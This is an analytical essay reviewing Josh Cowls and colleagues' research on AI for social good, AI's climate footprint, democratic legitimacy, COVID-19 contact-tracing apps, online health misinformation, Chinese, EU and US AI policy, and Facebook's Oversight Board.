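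It isn't clear that officials needed such explanations. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, tested a successor to HEALER with 713 homeless young people. They compared a group whose peer leaders were chosen by the software, and another whose leaders were chosen for their popularity, with a group that had no peer leaders. Compared with the group without leaders, the software's group had 31 per cent lower odds of recent anal sex without a condom, a statistically significant difference. The odds in the popular leaders' group were an estimated 20 per cent lower, which was not significant. The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to show that choosing leaders with the software works better than choosing them for their popularity. The outcomes were also self-reported, and 42 per cent of participants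 missed the three-month survey.

Wilder and colleagues reply directly to the seven factors. In their experience, explainability was not a primary requirement, as long as the software interacted simply with the outside world. Telling young people why the researchers wanted to know about their friends mattered a great deal, and made them much more willing to answer. This supports the half of the fourth factor about transparent purposes. The project also supports the case for incremental deployment, because pilot studies showed that Facebook, HEALER's original source of data, was a poor guide to who knew whom at the centres.

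### Should designers hide how a system works?

Under the second factor, designers should sometimes hide how inputs affect outputs, but under the fourth they should explain. Floridi and colleagues quote the data scientist Rayid Ghani on software that predicts which police officers will get into trouble. An officer who has used force twice in the past 80 days might be careful for the next ten, until the count goes back to zero.

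How bad this is depends on the indicator. An officer who is careful for ten days has really improved, if briefly, because the police force wants its officers to use less force, but inflating a maths grade doesn't help the student. Secrecy is most useful when an indicator is a poor substitute for what matters, so designers who choose better indicators will need less of it. Designers can also give different people different explanations. An auditor could see the whole model, and a student could learn which of her records raised her score, without the teacher knowing how much each grade counts. The drawback is that the teacher may be the person most likely to notice that the score is wrong.

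The word "essential" causes another problem, because Floridi and colleagues also say that leaving out a factor can be morally defensible. They reconcile the two by making it essential to *consider* each best practice, which designers may then reject only for a clear, demonstrable and morally defensible reason. The preprint's introduction lacks this clause, and the later version is more plausible. For instance, one university temporarily hid from students that a course assistant was a bot, because students might have phrased their questions differently if they had known.

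But the later version is also less demanding, since a developer can nearly always offer some reason, and the authors don't say who should judge it. They also apply this version unevenly, saying that no factor is more important than another but that falsifiability is essential for "all conceivable" projects. It would be clearer to call testable safety a requirement and the other six factors strong defaults.

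### A database of 108 projects

Cowls and three colleagues next looked for projects that were already doing some good. They used the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that the United Nations set for 2030, as their benchmark, because countries had already agreed on them and there were established ways to measure progress. In a survey that ran from July 2018 to November 2020, they looked for projects that:

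- addressed at least one of the goals;
- used some real form of AI;
- had been in use in the field for at least six months;
- had documented positive impact, for which a website or newspaper article could be enough;
- showed little or no evidence of harmful side effects.

The researchers excluded projects run solely by companies with entirely proprietary systems. This left 108 projects, found in material in English, Spanish and French. Every goal had at least one project, and health had the most. Gender equality, peace and justice, and partnerships each had fewer than five. The researchers suspect that such problems are harder to formalise than, say, the allocation of energy or water. They also warn that projects based and funded in one part of the world may not meet needs elsewhere. Of the 28 projects on climate action, only four were in the Global South, in Argentina, Peru and Chile.

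The database shows where people were trying to use AI, but it gives little evidence of how often they succeeded. It excluded projects without reported benefits, and a project that nobody had examined closely could easily have no recorded harms. For the same reason, the researchers' statement that the 108 projects correspond with the seven factors doesn't show that the factors lead to success. Showing that would require a comparison with projects that failed.

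Collections also differ a lot in how many climate projects they include. In *The AI gambit*, Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues (2021) compare the 28 climate projects with nine in a United Nations repository and five in another database. They also concede that the SDGs may not be ideal for this purpose. For example, one climate indicator counts the countries with strategies for reducing disaster risk, which is hard to connect to a single AI project.

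### Whose good, and who gets called good?

In 2021 Cowls wrote a short essay introducing a journal's special issue on AI for social good. He is more sceptical there than in his joint papers. He writes that overstating AI's potential helps politicians who want to look modern and start-ups that need money. A few technology companies that already dominate many areas of life also run units for socially good AI. He therefore asks whose good these projects serve, and who gets to be called good because of them.

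Cowls cites Jared Moore, who proposed the name "AI for not bad" in 2019 because he found "AI for social good" vague and not critical enough. Ben Green, another critic, argued that year that computer scientists lacked a developed account of what social good is and how their tools would bring it about. The two-part definition is less vague, but people can still disagree about what is "socially preferable". The SDGs are a better answer to the criticism because governments negotiated them in public, but a list of goals can't settle who should benefit when a project helps one group more than another.

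Cowls's second question applies to his own field too. Facebook, Google and Microsoft gave grants to the Oxford initiative behind the database. The preprint on the seven factors discloses that Google funded one of its authors and Facebook funded two others, and the working paper of *The AI Gambit* discloses that a Vodafone Institute fellowship supported Cowls and Tsamados. Such funding doesn't prove influence, but research that catalogues good uses of AI is convenient for companies that sell it, which makes it more concerning that the database requires little evidence of impact.

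### AI and the climate

*The AI gambit* takes its name from the chess move in which a player gives something up for a larger advantage. The advantage would be a better response to climate change, and the sacrifice would be accepting ethical risks and possibly higher emissions from AI itself.

Cowls and colleagues write that AI can improve understanding of the climate, for example by forecasting El Niño or wildfires, and can help reduce emissions, for example by managing electricity grids or predicting how much energy a building will need. They cite a 2018 report by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC that estimated environmental uses of AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1.5 to 4 per cent by 2030, compared with business as usual. That forecast comes partly from a company that sells AI, and many of the studies Cowls and colleagues cite tested AI only in simulations or on a small scale.

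The ethical risks are milder than in medicine or criminal justice, but they exist. For instance, software that places charging stations where people already own electric cars will favour richer areas and discourage people elsewhere from buying an electric car.

To show how large AI's own footprint could be, Cowls and colleagues estimated the emissions from training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced in 2020. OpenAI had not published enough detail, so they had to make assumptions:

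1. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.
2. An Nvidia V100 chip can in theory perform 28 × 10¹² of these per second, so a single chip would need about 355 years.
3. They entered this into an online calculator, assuming that Microsoft had done the work in the western United States, and got 223,920 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The result matches each chip drawing 300 watts, for a total of about 933,000 kilowatt-hours, and emissions of 0.24 kg per kilowatt-hour. This is roughly what 49 American cars emit in a year. On Amazon's servers, the figure would have been 279,900 kg, or 61 cars. Location can matter far more than the choice of provider, since the same training would cause about ten times the emissions in South Africa as in France. In another 2021 estimate, David Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from GPT-3's training higher, at about 552 tonnes, mainly because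 they assumed dirtier electricity.

Both figures cover only training. Cowls and colleagues focused on training because it was easier to check from research papers, but they noted that everyday use could consume more energy in products that run all the time. Everyday use now looks like the larger issue. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Longer tasks use much more, but even at that rate, about 3.9 billion prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 is estimated to have used, and a popular chatbot can receive that many within days.

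*The AI gambit* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres, which then used about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, could keep their demand nearly flat through 2022. In 2025 the agency estimated that they had used about 1.5 per cent in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Data centres also do work unrelated to AI, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth.

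The paper ends with 13 recommendations for European policymakers and AI researchers, intended to promote the use of AI against climate change while limiting AI's own emissions. Cowls and colleagues also want researchers to stop judging models by accuracy alone and to measure the models' carbon footprints systematically. They cite an analysis of 1,058 deep learning papers, most of which gave no details of the computing they required. The calculator used for GPT-3 needs only the type of chip, the hours of training, the region and the cloud provider, which any developer could publish.

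## Public health, governments and platforms: who should decide

A project can satisfy all seven factors even if the people it affects never agreed to it. It may then lack legitimacy, meaning that whoever made the decision had no right to make it for everyone else.

### Asking the public about AI

Cowls addressed this problem in "Deciding How to Decide", a chapter he wrote alone for *The 2019 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, edited by Burr and Milano (2020). He starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who warned about a century ago that the state was becoming an ever more rational bureaucracy. Cowls thinks AI continues this trend by reducing people to what a system can process. He sees a "democratic deficit" when organisations introduce such systems without considering what the public wants. In his view, obeying the law and trusting the market are not enough, because the legitimacy of a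 use of AI depends partly on public opinion.

He therefore poses six questions about consulting people on AI: what to ask, how, where, when, why, and who should do the asking. These choices can change the result. A hospital that asks "Do you support software that saves lives?" will get different answers from one that asks "Would you accept less of a nurse's time because of a score?", and a hospital that asks after buying the software leaves people little to decide. Cowls expects politics to give messy answers, but prefers them to "coolly rational" systems with no democratic basis.

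Companies often make these decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps, and proposes milestones for judging how democratic such efforts are. In Anthropic's experiment, about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained a model on the result. But Anthropic still chose the question and decided how to use the answers.

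Public opinion is also a problematic source of legitimacy. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Stone and Mittelstadt complain that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with fairness, accuracy or efficiency. A popular system can still come from an agency that had no authority to introduce it. This is a good objection to governing by opinion poll, but a weaker one to the claim that an agency with authority should also consult the public. Stone and Mittelstadt have no easy replacement either, since they find that the usual philosophical accounts of a state's legitimacy fit automated decisions poorly.

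In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) asks more of citizens than Cowls does. He argues that people can agree on general goods such as security and fairness but not on what these require in practice. Governments and companies, he says, take a "technocratic shortcut" from the vague goal to detailed rules. His example is the December 2023 negotiations over the EU AI Act, which a small number of representatives conducted without citizens. He wants citizens' assemblies and civic education, and believes people have a duty to contribute to the common good as well as a right to be heard. The example is a little unfair, because elected members of the European Parliament took part and voters can remove them. Members of a citizens' assembly are not elected, so they would need some other justification for deciding on everyone's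 behalf.

### From principles to a treaty

*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) took a legal approach. This primer, on which Cowls was the fourth of six authors, explains an official study of whether AI needed new international law. It was written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and then had 47 member states.

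The study proposed nine principles, including human dignity, prevention of harm and accountability, and linked each to rights for individuals and duties for governments. Under the principle of democracy, people have rights to free elections, to diverse information and to form opinions without deception. Governments should counter voter manipulation, fight disinformation, make sure they can audit private AI systems, and attach binding conditions to the AI they buy.

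Like Munn, Leslie and colleagues doubt that voluntary codes are enough, although they value them for being flexible and quick to adopt. They also point out that existing law protects individual rights better than it protects elections and institutions. They argue for combining voluntary codes with mandatory rules, and say the Council could amend existing treaties, write a new one, or adopt something non-binding.

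The Council wrote a new treaty and opened it for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but each can choose how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it is considerably weaker than the study's list of duties. The list has an unresolved conflict, because a government that fights disinformation too eagerly will restrict the diverse information its citizens have a right to.

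### Sixteen questions for a contact-tracing app

In the spring of 2020, governments had little time to consult anyone. By June at least 47 contact-tracing apps were available. Many used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together, so that they could warn users who had been near someone who turned out to have COVID-19.

Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*, proposed four tests based on human rights law:

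- *necessity*: the app must help save lives, and there must be no better solution;
- *proportionality*: the situation must be grave enough to justify the possible harm;
- *scientific validity*: there must be evidence that the app will work, arrive in time, attract enough users and give accurate results;
- *time limits*: the app must have an explicit and reasonable end date.

Twelve more questions are about whether developers are building the app the right way. An ethical app should in theory satisfy all 16, but Cowls and his co-authors expect trade-offs. For example, an app that runs only on certain phones is easier to justify in South Korea, where more than 95 per cent of people had a smartphone in 2018, than in Japan, where 66 per cent did.

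Singapore's TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, is a useful test because some of the answers changed over time.

| Questions | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Necessary and proportionate? | It helped human tracers find contacts whom patients didn't know or remember | Arguable |
| 3. Effective, timely, popular and accurate? | It came early, but only about 25% of the population had downloaded it by mid-2020 | Not at first |
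| 4 and 16. End date and shutdown process? | There was no fixed date, though Singapore closed it in 2023 | No |
| 5–6. Voluntary, with consent? | In 2021 it became a condition of entry to many public places | Yes, then no |
| 7–8. Private and erasable? | Phones deleted old records, but the health ministry could identify users from uploaded data | Partly |
| 9–10. Purpose defined and limited? | Ministers promised to use it only for contact tracing, but police could get the data | Defined, not limited |
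| 11–12. Only for prevention, without enforcement? | It later served as an entry pass | Yes, then no |
| 13. Open source? | The government published a version of the code | Mostly |
| 14–15. Available and accessible to all? | It was free, and people could later carry a small device instead of a phone | Later, yes |

In January 2021, a minister told Singapore's parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Police had already sought it in a murder case. Parliament then limited this use to seven categories of serious crime. An official who relied on the privacy promise to answer the paper's question 10 would have got it wrong, because a different law gave police this power. This supports the paper's demand that an independent body carry out the assessment, rather than the designers or the government.

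The questions can also conflict. More than 90 per cent of Singapore's residents eventually had the TraceTogether app or device, but only after the government announced that people would need one to enter public places. That requirement made TraceTogether pass the test of popularity but fail the test of voluntariness, and the guidelines don't rank the two.

Morley and colleagues also relied too much on thresholds for adoption. They said Singapore needed 60 per cent of its population and Australia 40 per cent, and that an app that fails becomes unnecessary and therefore unethical. But Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the voluntary app for England and Wales had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months, although only about 28 per cent of the population used it regularly. The estimates depend on modelling and statistical comparisons between areas,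 but even the lower one is a large benefit. The app also did well on privacy, because it matched contacts on users' own phones instead of in a central database. The guidelines disclose that Floridi, one of their four authors, sat on the ethics advisory board for the British app project.

*Digital contact tracing and exposure notification* (Ranisch, Nijsingh and colleagues, 2020) likewise calls for ethical scrutiny before, during and after an app's introduction. TraceTogether shows why a single check at launch would not be enough.

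### Is bad information a public health problem?

The same four authors argued in *Public Health in the Information Age* (Morley, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) that public health bodies should also take responsibility for what people read online. They call the whole information environment the "infosphere" and describe its quality as a social determinant of health. Social determinants are conditions such as housing, education and work that affect people's health and that individuals often can't change by themselves. A standard model from 1991 arranges them in layers, from age, sex and genes at the bottom to general social and environmental conditions at the top. The paper adds information to the top layer, where public health bodies have the most influence.

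Earlier attempts to improve online health information had mostly failed. The World Health Organization once proposed a .health web domain for sites that met its quality standards, with random checks. Opponents replied that nobody could police the web and that no single body should have a veto over thousands of sites. The domain went to a private bidder, with no health criteria. Cowls and his co-authors noted that anyone could buy the address suicidetips.health.

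Critics of tougher controls worry about paternalism, autonomy, free speech and pluralism. Morley and colleagues have four replies:

- Education is necessary but not enough. In one experiment, attempts to correct false beliefs about vaccines at best did nothing and at worst reinforced them.
- States and platforms already restrict other content, such as terrorist material.
- Algorithms promote emotive and controversial posts, and people who find it hard to judge health information tend to treat likes and shares as signs of trustworthiness. Their choice of what to believe is therefore less autonomous than it seems.
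- False health information spreads like an infection, and the people most susceptible to it often have worse health already, so protecting them is a matter of justice.

The paper derives duties from this for public health bodies and platforms. Public health bodies should monitor false claims, study how they spread, test responses and enforce existing laws on advertising and consumer protection, with new laws where those fall short. Platforms should detect and deal with harmful content and protect accurate information. The paper divides the possible measures into prevention (automatically blocking the most dangerous content), protection (monitoring and removal) and promotion (making good information easier to find). Much as with tracing apps, any restriction must meet a pressing need and go no further than necessary.

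The reply about algorithms is fairly convincing, because even without intervention, users cannot judge freely if a platform's ranking already favours falsehoods. The precedent of terrorist content is weaker, because it shows that governments can restrict speech but not that they should do so here. The paper also relies on medicine having more agreement than politics, but concedes that this may be less true of emerging fields, and COVID-19 was one of those. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, but it stopped in May as more scientists and officials took a possible laboratory leak seriously. A health agency that ordered removals could make the same mistake, and its orders would be harder to escape. Promotion carries much less of this risk, so it is the easiest of the three to justify.

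### What China promised and what it did

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, build a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion), and help define the world's ethical norms for AI. In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2021), Huw Roberts, Cowls and colleagues examined the plan alongside many other policy documents, looking at three goals: international competition, economic growth and "social governance", which ranges from public services to surveillance. They found the plan less centralised than it looks, because the central government sets the direction and relies on local governments and private companies to carry it out.

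They also found a gap between ethics and practice. A 2019 set of Beijing principles, supported by Chinese research bodies and companies, called for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, while the authorities in Xinjiang were using facial recognition and other tools to watch the Uyghur minority. Privacy rules limited what companies could do with personal data but gave the state broad exceptions for security, so the ethical language had some effect, mostly on companies.

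Later policy has kept this pattern. Under rules in force since June 2025, a Chinese business generally can't make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, but facial recognition cameras remain legal in public places where public security requires them. However, China no longer relies mainly on principles. It has binding rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and added AI to its cybersecurity law from January 2026.

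### Comparing the EU, the US and China

Two later papers by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues compare governments' AI strategies. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021) examines what kind of society the EU and the US were aiming for, what each would give up to pursue it, how far each had met its aims, and what their differences meant for cooperation. It finds room for improvement in both, especially in the US. *Governing artificial intelligence in China and the European Union* (2023) compares high-level aims, how each government promoted AI in the public and private sectors, and who was supposed to benefit.

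| | Main emphasis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Ethical outcomes through fundamental rights | Could still learn from China |
| US | Innovation with light regulation | Most in need of improvement in the comparison with the EU |
| China | Innovation, and more recently "common prosperity" | Could learn from the EU |

These criteria are useful because they separate a government's aims from its results. But the verdicts depend partly on values. Someone who cares most about cheap new medicines might rank the three differently from someone who cares most about privacy, and comparing policy documents can't settle which ranking is right.

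The contrast between the EU and the US was especially sharp in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety that January, and his July action plan promised to remove rules that slowed AI down. The EU was phasing in the AI Act but becoming more worried about competitiveness. In November the European Commission proposed to delay the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which made the EU's progress towards its stated aims look less secure.

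### What does the EU mean by digital sovereignty?

EU leaders increasingly say that Europe needs "digital sovereignty" to protect its values. In *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues tried to find out what these leaders mean by the term. They collected 180 EU web pages that used it in the previous year and identified the policies that officials connected with it, in areas such as data governance, platform power and cybersecurity. They then assessed whether those policies were likely to work. They treat sovereignty as legitimate control over data, software, hardware and services.

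They found no agreed definition of sovereignty, and without one nobody could tell whether the agenda was succeeding. For example, a French hospital might move its records from an American company's servers in Virginia to the same company's servers in Paris. Whether this counts as sovereignty depends on the definition, because Europe gains some control over where the data are, but an American court may still be able to order the company to hand them over.

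The Commission filled part of the gap in October 2025, when it published a framework for buying cloud services. The framework scores suppliers on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, supply chains and control of data. The hospital would get a usable answer from these scores. But the framework covers only cloud services, and it measures control without assessing whether those in control have a right to it. A European company can therefore have a perfect score and be no more answerable to the public than an American one.

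### Facebook's "supreme court"

Facebook tried to answer that kind of criticism by creating its own institution. According to Hertie School's *Metaphors matter* (2021), the idea of a "Supreme Court for Facebook" came in January 2018 from Noah Feldman, a law professor and friend of the company's chief operating officer. According to Douek's *Facebook's Oversight Board* (2019), Mark Zuckerberg made the same comparison in an interview, then announced in November 2018 that users would be able to appeal content decisions to an independent body. This Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020.

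In *Constitutional metaphors*, Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024) traced how the "supreme court" description spread through news coverage. They call any comparison between running a platform and traditional political ideas, such as statehood or democracy, a "constitutional metaphor". They examined whether the comparison is accurate and what political effects it has. They worry that such comparisons make a company's own arrangements look like public institutions.

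Meta, Facebook's parent company, writes the rules that the Oversight Board applies, pays for the Board through a trust and decides which of its products the Board can review. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not. A supreme court gets its authority from a constitution and usually applies laws that an elected legislature has passed. Describing the Board as a court may lead people to assume that its authority has a similar source. The Hertie School post calls the comparison "deeply misleading" and says that it helps the company's public relations.

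The news coverage shows that the metaphor became common, but not how much it changed anyone's view of Facebook. Readers may have taken "supreme court" as shorthand, or even as a joke about Zuckerberg's ambitions. The comparison can also hurt the company, since people who expect a court will notice when the Board lacks a court's powers.

Under its cross-check programme, Meta gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra review before removing them. The Oversight Board learned how large the programme was only after a newspaper published leaked documents, and complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Unlike the Board, a court could have ordered the company to produce the documents. Discussing the programme, Verfassungsblog (2022) argued that the Board had copied a liberal constitutional story to gain legitimacy, and that this limited how much it could improve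 the legitimacy and transparency of platform governance.

The Board does have some influence. It publishes its reasons, and Meta has adopted many of its recommendations, such as telling users more clearly which rule they broke. But in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech without waiting for the Board's advice. In April the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without publishing any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board could not strike down the new rules, so it recommended that Meta assess those effects.
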